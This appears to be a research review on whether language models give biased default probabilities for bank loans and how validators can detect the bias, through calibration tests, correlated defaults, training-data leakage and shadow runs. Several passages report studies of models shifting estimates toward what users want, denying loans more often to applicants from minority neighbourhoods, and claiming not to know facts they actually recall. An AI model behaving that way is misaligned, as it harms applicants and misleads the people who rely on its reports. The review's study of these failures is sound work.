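Unaided models carry some information about the future. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six Claude and Qwen models 3,000 questions from Polymarket, another prediction market, and asked for a probability with no further context. On the later questions, the four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192, better than the 0.216 that would come from giving every question the overall frequency of "yes". The smaller Qwen model did worse than that baseline, at 0.234.

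The evidence on calibration is less consistent. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), all the selected models were better calibrated than market prices on 1,367 events. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that models were typically overconfident about likely events but reasonably well calibrated when they gave probabilities below 10%. The result below 10% conflicts with Claude's record on Kalshi, and most probabilities of default fall in that range.

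### Default and bankruptcy

Kostrzewa, Furman and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test to the lender's problem in *Are Foundation Models Useful for Bankruptcy Prediction?* They used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open Meta model that was already behind the best models of the time. They drew test samples of 20,000 from more than a million annual records of Czech, Hungarian, Polish and Slovak companies, turned each company's figures into text, and asked the model for a prediction and a probability. They defined distress by three accounting thresholds, such as negative equity, rather than by missed payments. Only 0.31% of the records in the one-year-ahead data met that definition.

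The model ranked firms fairly well, with an AUC of 0.914 one year ahead, against 0.968 for XGBoost, a standard machine learning method. Its probabilities were much worse, and clustered at 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9. The lowest of these is about 30 times the true frequency, so the model greatly overstated the risk unless it also gave very many firms probabilities close to zero. Stating 10% for a firm with a true risk of 0.31% is an error of about +3.6 in log-odds, twelve times the lender's bias and in the opposite direction.

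*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found the same problem outside bankruptcy. Across 316 prediction tasks on 31 datasets, models such as GPT-4o-mini often got the absolute level of risk wrong but ranked the cases in roughly the right order. A constant shift in log-odds has this effect because it changes every probability without changing their order.

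Nobody knows the true PD of a real borrower. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by simulating an economy of companies with set levels of cash, debt and other characteristics. A company defaults when its obligations exceed its resources, after a random adjustment. A short credit memo discloses some of the facts, and the rules of the simulation give the exact chance of default for any company that fits the memo. For one healthcare company with strong cash flow and limited access to refinancing, that chance is 12.3%. The researchers gave sixteen models 25 example memos with outcomes and then tested them on 300 new ones, repeating the exercise three times. Claude Sonnet 5.5 came closest to the true probabilities in credit risk.

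Dai and colleagues scored the models by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the distance between two sets of probabilities but doesn't show whether a model's estimates are too high or too low. Subtracting the true PD from the stated PD for each memo in their study would give the direction and size of the error without a year's wait for defaults. The result would still apply to an artificial economy in which 21.1% of companies default, and a model might err differently on real firms that default a fifth as often.

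Datta and Prahallad (2026), in *When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?*, used real credit card defaults to measure how well models rank borrowers by risk. A language model that had seen a few labelled examples had an AUC of 0.72, against 0.79 for a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees. The language model's AUC rose to 0.78 when the researchers put the random forest's PD into the prompt. Their other figures imply that without that PD, the language model flagged about 12% fewer borrowers as defaulters than actually defaulted. This shortfall isn't evidence of a signed bias, because a perfectly calibrated model could also produce it by flagging only borrowers who were more likely than not to default.

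There is therefore little evidence specific to credit. It consists mainly of an older model's forecasts of accounting distress, a simulation and some comparisons of ranking. None of it shows which way a current model would err on small-business loans, or by how much.

### How wording and context move the number

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, set out to measure direction without waiting for outcomes. They wrote 60 short scenarios, such as a person taking an exam, and asked sixteen models separately for the probability of the good outcome and of the bad one. The two answers should add up to 100%. Their measure, which they call skew, is:

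skew = P(good) − (100 − P(bad))

Fourteen models had a positive skew, which the paper describes as optimism, ranging from +4.2 to +16.6 points. The exceptions were Claude Opus 4.6, at −5.1 points, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, at −7.7.

Skew measures whether a model's answers about the good and bad outcomes are consistent, so "optimism" is the wrong name for it. The formula simplifies to P(good) + P(bad) − 100, which stays the same if the two answers are swapped. A model that gives 60% to success and 60% to failure has a skew of +20 but favours neither. If success has at most a 50% chance, a model that gives it 80% and failure 20% is too optimistic, yet its skew is zero. A bank therefore cannot infer from a positive skew that a model understates defaults.

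A positive skew means that asking for the chance of default gives a higher PD than asking for the chance of repayment and subtracting it from 100. If GPT-5.4 treated loans like these scenarios, the two methods would differ by ten percentage points on average. But most of the scenarios had plausible probabilities between 20% and 80%, and the gap may be much smaller for loans with a PD around 3%.

Extra context moved the estimates further. One favourable sentence, such as one saying that a founder had ten years of industry experience, raised them by 13 to 15 points in the two models tested. An unfavourable sentence lowered them by 7 to 10 points. Some of that movement is justified, since experience is relevant. But loan applications contain many such sentences, many of them written by the applicant, and a model that gives them too much weight will assign lower PDs to firms that describe themselves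 better.

Small changes in the wording of a question can affect a model's answer as much as new facts. One of Braun's tests asked whether contracts contained a cap on liability, and the correct answer was yes in exactly half of 1,246 cases. A neutral wording produced 95% yes answers, and a wording that asked explicitly for yes or no produced 56%. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) found that the choice and order of words strongly affected the probabilities of earlier models, even on basic numerical problems. The order of facts in a loan file often depends only on how the application form is laid out.

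The bias also depends on how a bank gets the probability from the model, so two banks with the same model and the same files could find different biases. A developer can ask the model to state a percentage. Because a model generates text by giving a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one), the developer can instead read off the probability of the token "yes". According to *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (2024), models trained to follow instructions were overconfident when their token probabilities were used and better calibrated when they stated a number.

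Prompts designed to improve forecasts have a poor record. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 prompts on four models and 100 questions, including instructions to think about base rates. None significantly improved accuracy over a minimal prompt, according to a summary in *Automated Oracle* by the blogger accelxr. A prompt can also make forecasts worse. When *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting* used a narrative prompt, two Claude Sonnet models gave probabilities of about 50% to events that happened 80% of the time.

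A model might also shift its estimate towards what the user seems to want, which researchers call sycophancy. Cho and Koshiyama tested this by changing the subject of a scenario from "a person" to "you" or "your friend", and estimates moved by less than two points. That change puts much less pressure on a model than a loan officer who writes that the client is excellent and the branch needs the business, so the experiment gives no reason to think the PD would hold steady in that case.

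### Differences between groups of applicants

*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes a mortgage experiment by Bowen and co-authors, who built 6,000 applications from 1,000 real records, varying the applicant's race and credit score. When they submitted the applications to GPT-4 Turbo, they found measurable racial disparities in its underwriting decisions for otherwise identical applicants.

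Agarwal and colleagues removed race from the application and varied the neighbourhood. They took 8,373 real applications from areas with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations and paired each with a copy set in a mostly White area that had a similar relative income and was in the same city region. The applicant's finances were identical in both versions. Four small open models approved or denied each one. Llama-3.1-8B had the widest gap, in New York, where it denied 54.7% of applications from Hispanic areas and 34.0% of the copies set in mostly White areas. Two other models also denied the original applications significantly more often in most comparisons. Mistral-7B's decisions barely differed, but when it denied both versions, it tended to give more reasons for denying the one from the minority area. Instructions to ignore the neighbourhood did not reliably narrow the gaps and sometimes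 widened them.

A gap in these approval decisions can't be converted into a gap in PDs, because a small difference in estimated risk changes many outcomes if many applicants are close to the cut-off. The decisions also don't show whether the models overestimate or underestimate risk overall. Real lenders had denied all of the original applications, and Llama-3.1-8B approved nearly half of those from Hispanic areas in New York. This doesn't establish that the model was too lenient, because the prompt omitted the applicant's credit history, which may have been the lender's reason for the denial.

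Measuring signed bias for each group requires data on which borrowers defaulted. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) used such data to evaluate a conventional risk model rather than a language model. The researchers trained it on a fintech lender's data without using race or gender. The model was well calibrated for White, Asian and Hispanic borrowers, but it significantly underestimated the default risk of Black borrowers and slightly overestimated that of women. Leaving a characteristic out of a model thus does not make the bias equal across groups, and a language model that passed a test like Agarwal's could still have a different signed bias for each group.

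### Favoured stocks and subjects

Language models also show financial biases unrelated to the applicant's identity. *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) recorded daily calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks, mostly in technology, from February to November 2026. Excluding "hold", 98% of Claude's calls were to buy, as were 92% of Gemini's and 73% of DeepSeek's. Only 54% of Claude's calls were right over roughly the next month.

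The contrast between 98% and 54% exaggerates the bias. If each stock has a 55% chance of rising, "buy" is the better call every time, and a model with perfectly calibrated probabilities would never say "sell". Zhang's evidence of bullishness is stronger for periods after the market had fallen. When all three models made a call on the same stock in those periods, all three said "buy" 95.6% of the time. The ledger covers one set of stocks on one market, so it cannot show whether models favour one country's firms over another's, but Zhang cites other work that found built-in preferences in investment analysis and for particular financial products.

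Language models may favour AI itself. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a bias towards the field, based on how prominently models recommend AI and how their estimates of AI salaries compare with administrative records. If that bias carried over to credit, a software firm could lower its estimated PD by describing its product as AI. A bank could easily test this by submitting the same file with and without the description.

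### Proposed causes

One suspected cause of overconfidence is training on human approval. After a model has learned from large amounts of text, developers usually train it further to give answers that people rate highly, and Nel suggests that this rewards confident answers. In a portfolio of low PDs, overconfidence would appear as a negative signed bias.

Cho and Koshiyama provide the most direct evidence that this later training matters. They compared eleven models before and after it. Skew rose by 15 to 41 points in all four Llama pairs and fell by 6 to 16 points in all five Qwen pairs. The initial training was the same within each pair, so the later training probably caused the change. The comparison doesn't show which part of that training was responsible, and two of the Llama models gave usable answers only about 60% of the time before the later training. Because skew measures consistency,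 the result doesn't establish that Llama's training made it underestimate failure.

A more practical explanation is that the prompt lacks a base rate. A loan file describes one firm and does not show how many similar firms defaulted, so the model has to estimate that figure from its training. When Cho and Koshiyama stated the rate in the scenario, such as 25% of applicants being accepted, every model repeated it and the skew disappeared. This result is encouraging, but the task was easy because the models only had to copy a number. A lender needs the model to start from the portfolio's base rate of 4% and adjust it for one firm's accounts, and an error could return in that adjustment.

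Examples in the prompt can also supply a base rate, but it may be false. In one version of their test, Kostrzewa and colleagues showed Llama ten distressed companies and ten sound ones, which suggests a distress rate of 50% in a population where the true rate was below 1%. Dai and colleagues drew examples from the simulated population itself. Going from no examples to 50 improved both tested models' probabilities in credit risk, but it doubled the error of one of them, GPT-5.6 Luna, in a task about accepting academic papers.

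Rounding is the simplest of the proposed causes. People write 5%, 10% and 90% far more often than 3.7%, and a model that learned from their writing may also produce those figures more often. Llama's clusters fit this explanation. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* found that how common a number is affects the probability a model assigns to it. Asking for two decimal places reversed some predictions in *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models* (2024). Small amounts of rounding cause large errors when risk is low. Moving from 3% to 5% changes the log-odds by 0.53, nearly twice the lender's bias. A model that answers in whole percentages and never goes below 1% will overstate the risk of every firm whose true PD is 0.4%.

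### Is the direction stable?

If the bank holds the model and the question fixed, the direction of the error is fairly stable. When Cho and Koshiyama changed the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, skew moved by at most one point in the two models they checked. They also ran seventeen models in six languages, and no model's skew changed sign between languages. Rewording the general instructions did not change the direction either.

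The bias is much less stable when the question changes. In a small pilot with seven models and ten scenarios, Cho and Koshiyama asked how significant the opportunities and the risks were, and every model had a positive skew, between +16 and +42 points. When they asked how strongly the models recommended acting and not acting, six of the seven had a negative skew, between −13 and −69. A bank should not expect a bias it measured on a model's stated PDs to carry over to the same model's recommendations to approve or refuse.

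The direction of the error also varies among models from the same developer and within the same model family. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a skew of +6.1, while Claude Opus 4.6 had a skew of −5.1. Among Qwen3 models after their later training, skew ranged from −21.4 for the smallest to +2.1 for a mid-sized one. Upgrading to a newer model does not reliably improve the probabilities. Li and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 had a significantly worse Brier score than Opus 4.1 on the same questions.

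The direction of error also differs across tasks when models forecast real outcomes. Four models overstated the risk that cancer trials would stop, Llama almost certainly overstated the risk of corporate distress, and Claude Opus 4.5 understated the chance of events it considered very unlikely. Because these studies used different models as well as different tasks, their results cannot separate the effect of the model from the effect of the task. Separating them would require testing successive versions of one model on the same loans with the same prompt.

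The lender's bias of −0.298 is therefore specific to one model version, one prompt and one population of borrowers. The lender could correct for it by adding 0.298 to every log-odds. If the vendor then replaced the model with a version whose bias was +0.298, the new model would give 5.3% for a firm with a true PD of 4%, and the old correction would raise that to 7.0%.

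## Can a bank detect the bias from outcomes?

With 2,000 borrowers, standard tests can detect the gap between a predicted default rate of 3% and an actual rate of 4%. These tests assume that firms default independently, but firms tend to fail together in bad years. Once a validator allows for that, one year of defaults provides very little evidence about a one-percentage-point bias. Old loan files could supply more years, but a language model's training data may include what happened in those years.

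According to the Federal Reserve's current guidance, outcomes analysis helps a bank evaluate expert judgement when a model's design relies heavily on it. The guidance excludes generative AI, but this reasoning suits a language model, which resembles a credit officer more than a scorecard. The language model was not fitted to the lender's defaults, a validator cannot check its parameters against credit theory, and the explanation it writes for a PD may not describe how it arrived at the number. The best evidence available is therefore how its PDs have compared with actual default rates.

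A credit officer's old forecasts count as a record because the officer made them before anyone knew the outcomes. A language model that rates a 2019 file today does so after the outcome, so its rating is not a record in the same sense. The model is easier to test in other respects, because a bank can freeze one version and have it rate 2,000 files in a day, whereas an officer rates far fewer and changes with experience.

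### Tests of calibration and what they do with the sign

The simplest test compares the number of defaults with the number expected. For N borrowers with the same stated PD p, of whom D default:

z = (D − Np) / √(Np(1 − p))

The lender expected 60 defaults and saw 80, so z is 20/7.63, or 2.62. If the true PD were 3% and firms defaulted independently, the binomial probability of 80 or more defaults would be about 0.7%. A positive z means the PDs were too low, so z has the opposite sign to the signed bias. When PDs differ between borrowers, the validator replaces Np with the sum of the PDs and Np(1 − p) with the sum of p(1 − p) over all borrowers.

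The European Central Bank (ECB) prescribes a close relative of this test. The ECB's *Instructions for supervised entities on how to complete the form* (2024) require the large banks it supervises to report validation results for all their approved internal models. For PDs, the ECB's *Instructions for reporting the validation results of internal models* (2019) specify the Jeffreys test:

p-value = F(PD; D + ½, N − D + ½)

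Here F is the cumulative beta distribution. The test starts from a standard neutral assumption about the unknown default rate, updates it with the observed defaults, and gives the probability that the true PD is below the stated one. For the lender, this probability is about 0.006, which is strong evidence that 3% is too low. The test is one-sided, so only a low value counts against the model, but a value near 1 is still a clear sign that the PDs are too high. With 40 defaults instead of 80, it would be about 0.998.

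The ECB applies this test to the final PD, after any manual overrides and extra margins. If the lender raised every PD from 3% to 4% as a precaution, the model would pass even though its bias had not changed. Validators of a language model should therefore also test its raw output, because testing the adjusted output shows only whether the bank's adjustments were large enough.

The Hosmer–Lemeshow test sorts borrowers into groups, usually by PD, and adds up the squared gaps:

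H = Σ (D_g − N_g p_g)² / (N_g p_g(1 − p_g))

Squaring removes the sign, so a group with too many defaults and a group with too few both raise H. The test is also poor at detecting a small error in the same direction in every group. If the lender's 2,000 firms fell into ten groups of 200, each with 8 defaults where the model predicted 6, H would be 6.9, far below the 18.3 needed for significance at the 5% level. Default counts would vary more between real groups, which would raise H, but the test would still detect the lender's bias only about half the time, compared with about 80% for the one-sided binomial test.

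Tasche also discusses the Spiegelhalter test, which compares a model's Brier score with the score expected if its PDs were correct. Unlike the Brier score itself, this comparison can show whether there were too many defaults or too few. The actual score minus the expected score is the average of (1 − 2p) × (outcome − p), and 1 − 2p is positive for every PD below 50%. In an ordinary loan portfolio, a positive difference therefore means more defaults than the PDs predicted. When all PDs are equal, the standardized difference equals z.

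A calibration regression gives the most information. The validator fits this equation to the outcomes:

log-odds of default = a + b × log-odds of the stated PD

A perfectly calibrated model has an intercept of a = 0 and a slope of b = 1. If the model shifts every borrower's log-odds by −0.298, the regression should give a slope of 1 and an intercept of +0.298, which is the correction the PDs need. A slope below 1 indicates overconfidence. For example, if the model multiplies the log-odds by 1.094, the slope should be 1/1.094, or 0.914, and the intercept should be 0.

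The intercept can mislead when the validator estimates it together with the slope. It is the predicted log-odds for a borrower with a stated PD of 50%, and a small-business portfolio has almost no such borrowers, so a small error in the slope causes a large error in the intercept. Validators commonly fix the slope at 1 to estimate the signed bias from the intercept, then estimate the slope separately. With the slope fixed at 1, the intercept in the running example is 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.52, equivalent to a true PD between 3.2% and 5.0%. The interval is more useful to an approver than a p-value because it shows how large the bias might be.

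The slope is harder to estimate. The lender's firms all have a stated PD of 3%, so its data contain no information about the slope. Even if the log-odds varied with a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the slope with about 80 defaults would be roughly 0.12, which is too large to distinguish a slope of 0.914 from a slope of 1.

| Test | Result for the lender | Does it keep the direction? |
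|---|---|---|
| Binomial | z = +2.62 | Yes |
| Jeffreys | p-value = 0.006 | Yes; near 0 means too low, near 1 too high |
| Hosmer–Lemeshow, ten even groups | 6.9, against a critical value of 18.3 | No |
| Spiegelhalter | +2.62 | Yes, if PDs are below 50% |
| Calibration regression, slope fixed at 1 | Intercept +0.30 (0.07 to 0.52) | Yes |

### How many borrowers the tests need

Before running a test, a validator should work out whether it could find the bias at all. The number of borrowers needed to detect a true PD of p₁ when the model states p₀, with an 80% chance of success in a one-sided 5% test, is approximately:

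N = [1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

N is about 1,990 for 3% against 4%, so the lender has just enough borrowers. With 200 borrowers, the chance of detection falls to about 24%. A small lender would learn almost nothing from a pass, because a model with the full bias would pass about three times out of four. Halving the gap to 3% against 3.5% raises N to about 7,600.

Detecting the bias depends more on the number of defaults than on the number of loans. Suppose the same shift of −0.298 affects a safer portfolio, where the model outputs a PD of 0.40% and the true PD is 0.54%. The lender would need about 14,300 borrowers to detect it, but they would produce about 77 defaults, almost the same as the 80 from 1,990 riskier firms.

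Splitting the portfolio into grades makes the bias harder to detect. The ECB requires a Jeffreys test for the whole portfolio and one for every rating grade, which helps find errors confined to one grade. But ten grades of 200 firms each have only a 24% chance of revealing the lender's bias. Running more tests also makes a false alarm more likely. A perfect model will fail at least one of ten independent tests at the 5% level about 40% of the time. *Validation of credit default probabilities via multiple testing procedures* (2010) addresses this by combining exact binomial tests for each grade with procedures that account for the number of tests. The portfolio test works better for a bias that affects all borrowers alike.

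### Why a bad year looks like a bias

All of these calculations assume that defaults are independent, but a recession, a rise in interest rates or the closure of a large local employer can push many firms into default at once. Tasche (2003), in *A traffic lights approach to PD validation*, argued that this makes the standard binomial test unsuitable, and derived critical values from the credit model behind the Basel rules, the international standards for bank capital.

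That model gives each firm a hidden measure of financial health:

health of firm i = √ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × eᵢ

M is a shock that all firms share, eᵢ is the firm's own luck, and both follow a standard normal distribution. The asset correlation ρ determines how much the shared shock matters. A firm defaults if its health falls below a threshold set by its PD. In a year with shock M, the default rate in a large portfolio is:

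default rate = Φ[(Φ⁻¹(PD) − √ρ × M) / √(1 − ρ)]

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a true PD of 3% and an asset correlation of 0.12, the default rate exceeds 8.1% in one year out of twenty. To reject the lender's 3% at the usual 5% level, a validator would need about 162 defaults among the 2,000 firms, compared with 73 if defaults were assumed to be independent.

Even if the PDs were exactly right, the default rate would therefore reach 4%, or 80 defaults, in about one year out of four. If defaults were independent, 80 of them would be about 23 times as likely with a true PD of 4% as with one of 3%. With the correlation, they are only about 1.2 times as likely, so the year of data gives the lender hardly any evidence about which PD is right.

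In another example, from Tasche, 19 defaults have a probability of 0.7% if borrowers default independently, but 11.1% with a correlation of only 5%. The Jeffreys test has the same weakness because it also assumes independence. According to *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios* (2011), there is no easy way to calculate the corresponding estimates when defaults are correlated.

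Evidence from European banks suggests that the problem is large in practice. *Systematic backtesting of probability of default models with regulatory data* (Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues, 2026) used reports that banks submitted to the European Banking Authority between 2017 and 2024. The standard binomial test classified 16.7% of exposures to small and medium-sized companies as having PDs that were too low. Correcting for correlation between firms and between successive years reduced the share to around 3%, so more than four-fifths of the apparent failures depended on the assumption of independence. Some of the PDs that passed the corrected test may still have been inaccurate, because a test that allows for correlation also misses more real errors.

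Casellina and colleagues also found that reported PDs were on average about 1.5 times the default rates that followed. This is partly because banks add margins of conservatism to these PDs, which should represent long-run averages rather than forecasts for a single year. The ratio of PD to default rate varied widely between banks, from around 0.5 at the 10th percentile to around 7 at the 90th. The lender's ratio is 0.75 (3% divided by 4%), well inside that range.

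Adding borrowers does not solve the problem if they all face the same economy. With a correlation of 0.12, a one-year test has only about a 10% chance of detecting a true PD of 4%, however large the portfolio. Testing over more years helps because each year brings a new shock, but the lender would need about 45 years for an 80% chance of detection, or about eight if the correlation were 0.02. Both figures assume that each year's shock is independent of the last. Default rates tend to stay high or low for several years, so the lender would need more years than these figures suggest. It would need fewer if it lent across regions and industries that face different shocks.

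The argument depends on the correlation between defaults, which the bank also has to estimate, usually from few years of data. Tasche says that assuming independence can be reasonable if the PDs already reflect the state of the economy, because a shared shock then moves the predictions along with the defaults. The assumption is not reasonable for PDs averaged over a full economic cycle. A language model's PDs fit neither description. The loan file may contain recent accounts, but the model has no information about the economy after its training data end unless the prompt supplies it. A bank that relies on independence should show that the model's average PD rises when conditions worsen.

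These numbers also help interpret the "persistent deviations" that the Federal Reserve mentions as grounds for recalibration. A correct model produces a year at 4% a quarter of the time, but three such years in a row would have a probability of about 1.5% if the years were independent. A bank could write such a threshold into its policy, but the vendor would probably have replaced the model by the third year.

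### Why old loan files mislead

Instead of waiting for new outcomes, a lender with ten years of loan files could run the language model on all of them in a few days and compare its PDs with the known defaults. However, the model has already learned from text about all of those years, up to its training cutoff. A scorecard developer can avoid this problem by fitting the formula to some years and testing it on later ones, which is normal practice.

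In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model with a cutoff of October 2023, for past values of economic series. It recalled the exact level of the S&P 500 share index on some dates, and unemployment rates to a tenth of a percentage point, but it could not recall values from after the cutoff. They also prove that no analysis of a model's answers can determine how well it would have forecast outcomes it has already seen, because skill and memory can produce the same answer.

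Few small firms are prominent enough for this kind of recall. A bakery that stopped repaying its loan in 2019 has probably left no trace in any training text. But training text also covers what happened to bakeries in general, to interest rates and to the economy. Lopez-Lira and colleagues suggest asking whether an analyst's answer would change if the analyst knew what came next. For a restaurant's PD at the end of 2019, it obviously would. A model that rates that 2019 file today may raise the PD because its training text covers the pandemic, and then appear to have predicted a wave of failures that no lender expected.

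Such knowledge tends to hide a signed bias. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, describe a forecast affected by memory as a mixture:

forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

The outcome is 1 or 0, and w is the weight the model gives to what it remembers. If w is the same for every borrower, averaging both sides gives a measured signed bias of (1 − w) times the real one. With w at 0.3, the lender's bias of −1 point would shrink to −0.7, and the number of independent borrowers needed to detect it would rise from about 1,990 to about 4,300. Memory distorts the Brier score more, since a weight of 0.3 provides 51% of the improvement that perfect memory would bring. A back-test on old files therefore exaggerates a model's accuracy more than it conceals its bias, but both errors favour approving the model.

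The formula assumes that memory always pulls a forecast towards the truth. Zhang and Stadie tested its consequences by training two copies of a Qwen model on the same text, but including documents that stated the outcomes of forecasting questions for only one copy. That copy's advantage grew with the number of documents per question and disappeared on questions with no such documents. The formula overstated the effect on the hardest questions. They also showed that leakage is greatest where the outcome was surprising and the training text covered it well. An unexpected recession meets both conditions, so memory would distort the results most in the years that are most useful for testing a PD model.

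Some leaks come from the loan files rather than the model. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, separates knowledge stored in a model's parameters from inputs that nobody had at the time of the decision. A loan file may contain documents added after approval, such as restated accounts or a letter from a debt collector, so the lender has to rebuild each file as it stood on the approval date. If the model can search the web, it may also find the firm's insolvency notice. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows that limiting a search engine to older pages doesn't reliably prevent this, because websites update pages without changing their dates.

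Paleka and colleagues also describe leaks in the choice of questions. At least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset were included only because the event had happened early. Lenders can easily make the same mistake, for example by testing the model in December on all loans from the past year with a known outcome. A June loan that has defaulted goes into the sample, while a June loan that the firm is still repaying stays out because its twelve months are not over. The sample then contains too many defaults. Unlike memory, this error makes correct PDs appear to have a negative bias.

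### Can a bank keep the outcomes out?

Telling the model to ignore what it learned about events after a certain date does not stop it from using that knowledge. Lopez-Lira and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether US economic growth had exceeded 2.5% in each quarter. It was right for 97.6% of quarters before 2010 and 98.0% of quarters afterwards. For quarters after its real training cutoff, its accuracy was 40%.

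Asking the model what it knows is not much better. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) reports a test of 2,226 dated US financial facts, such as monthly inflation and share prices. GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, chose the right value for 76% of the facts that simple guessing strategies could not answer, but claimed to know only 38% of the full set. When it said it did not know a value, it still picked the right one 61% of the time, compared with about 27% by chance. When the researchers told it to answer as of an earlier date, its claims of knowledge fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy fell only from 76% to 75%. A bank that relied on such an instruction would mistake remembered values for predictions.

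A less direct test can reveal some memories. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) gave Llama-3.3-70B only a company's name and a date, and asked whether the share price rose or fell that day, with the option of answering that it did not know. They measured recall by adding the probabilities of "up" and "down". Recall dropped almost to zero for dates after the model's December 2023 cutoff. Before the cutoff, the model's readings of news headlines predicted share prices better where recall was higher, which suggests that memory contributed to the predictions.

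The measure records whether a model commits to an answer, which it can do even when it is guessing. Qian and colleagues found that the same Llama model's accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021, but it kept committing to answers until early 2023. By asking about each firm by name, a lender can find the few that appear in the model's training data with little effort. These questions would not show whether the model has learned that restaurants had a bad year, so the lender should also ask about default rates by industry and year.

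Removing names, dates and places from the files may not prevent the model from identifying the borrower or the period. Lopez-Lira and colleagues tested this kind of masking on transcripts of earnings calls. GPT-4o identified the furniture company Ethan Allen and the quarter from a transcript with every name, number, location and date masked, and it recognized all the masked calls by Apple, Meta and Microsoft. A small firm would be much harder to identify, but a reference to pandemic support loans would still reveal the year. If the lender also removes such clues and the figures in the accounts, the model no longer has the information it needs to estimate a PD, so the test measures bias on a different task.

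Some researchers have trained models only on text from before a fixed date, so these models cannot have memorized later events. But those that Qian and colleagues tested had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and scored close to chance even on facts from before their cutoffs. Testing a larger one would still not measure the bias of the model the lender plans to use.

Using only cases after the training cutoff avoids the problem in principle, if the bank can establish the date. Paleka and colleagues warn that a vendor's stated cutoff does not guarantee that the model knows nothing later. When they told GPT-4o that its cutoff was a month later than the official one, it gave details of a meeting held in that month, although it could have guessed them from earlier reports. Qian and colleagues found that models' knowledge generally ended at or before the stated cutoff. Both results can hold because a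 model can know a few facts from after the point where its general knowledge ends. Using only cases after the model's release date is safer, provided the vendor adds no newer information through hidden instructions.

A test of a twelve-month PD is clean only if the whole outcome period falls after the model's cutoff. GPT-5.5 has a documented cutoff of December 2025, so a PD dated January 2026 has no complete outcome until January 2027. A bank considering the model in early December 2026 would have no clean twelve-month cases. It could test defaults within six months instead, but there would be fewer of them, all from one economic period. Lopez-Lira and colleagues show that real skill and undetected memory give statistically indistinguishable results in a small clean sample, so such a sample is weak support for a large contaminated one. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026), which covers models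 that read central bank statements, similarly concludes that comparing forecasts with and without the suspect model requires more data than an economic series provides.

Comparing results before and after the cutoff can also mislead. Zhang and Stadie applied this check to five leading models, using only questions settled after the models' cutoffs, so the training data could not have contained the answers. Four models still appeared contaminated because they did better on the earlier questions. Training data is legitimately more informative about the period close to the cutoff, and that advantage fades with time.

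The proposed solution is to look for a sudden jump exactly at the cutoff, since legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, or to subtract the change in a comparable model that could not have seen the answers. GPT-5.5 showed such a jump in December 2025, based on 60 questions on one side of the date and 339 on the other. A lender with 80 defaults a year would have only about 20 in the three months on each side, and any change in the economy near that date would look like memory. The method is better suited to a group of banks that pool their data than to a single small lender.

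### Shadow running before approval

In a shadow run, the bank has the model rate real borrowers but makes its decisions as before. It stores each PD with the date, the model version, the prompt and the file, and waits for the outcomes. Any defaults happen after the model gives its PDs, so they cannot be in its training data. Paleka and colleagues call this kind of live forecasting the gold standard, and *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) follows the same principle by scoring models only on forecasts made before the official figures came out.

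The bank can rate all 2,000 existing borrowers on the first day, without waiting for new applications, and count the defaults over the next twelve months. Loan officers should not see the PDs during that time, because they might cut a firm's credit or watch it more closely, which could change whether it defaults. The model version and the prompt also have to stay fixed. If the vendor withdraws the version after eight months, the bank has only a partial record of a model it can no longer use.

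A shadow run cannot show what would have happened to firms the bank turned away. The bank's existing borrowers passed the old credit policy, and the model may have a different bias on applicants that policy rejected. If the bank later uses the model to approve such firms, the shadow results will not cover them.

A shadow run does not remove the correlation between defaults either. All borrowers in a given year share the same shock, so with an asset correlation of 0.12, the true PD would have to be about 15% for the bank to have an 80% chance of rejecting a stated PD of 3%. One year is still long enough to catch large errors, including overstatement. Suppose a model stated 10% for firms with a true risk of 0.31%, as Llama did for some companies in the bankruptcy study. If 10% were correct, the default rate would fall below 2.4% in only one year in twenty, so a rate near 0.3% would lead the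 bank to reject the stated PD. To detect an error of one percentage point, the bank needs either decades of outcomes or a way to cancel the shared shock, such as comparing the model with another one on the same borrowers in the same year.

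## What does comparison with challenger models show?

A challenger model is an alternative that a bank runs beside the model in use, to test it or stand in for it. Comparing the two on the same borrowers avoids the problem that makes a single year of defaults such weak evidence. Suppose two models give a firm default probabilities of p₁ and p₂, and y is the outcome, 1 for default and 0 for repayment. The difference between their errors is:

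(p₁ − y) − (p₂ − y) = p₁ − p₂

The outcome cancels when the lender compares the two models' log-odds, and so does any recession or boom that influenced it. The lender therefore doesn't have to wait a year for defaults, and it needs few files. If the gap between the log-odds varies from firm to firm with a standard deviation of 0.8, its average over 100 files has a standard error of 0.08. A gap of 0.30 would be easy to detect, whereas detecting a bias of that size from defaults could take decades.

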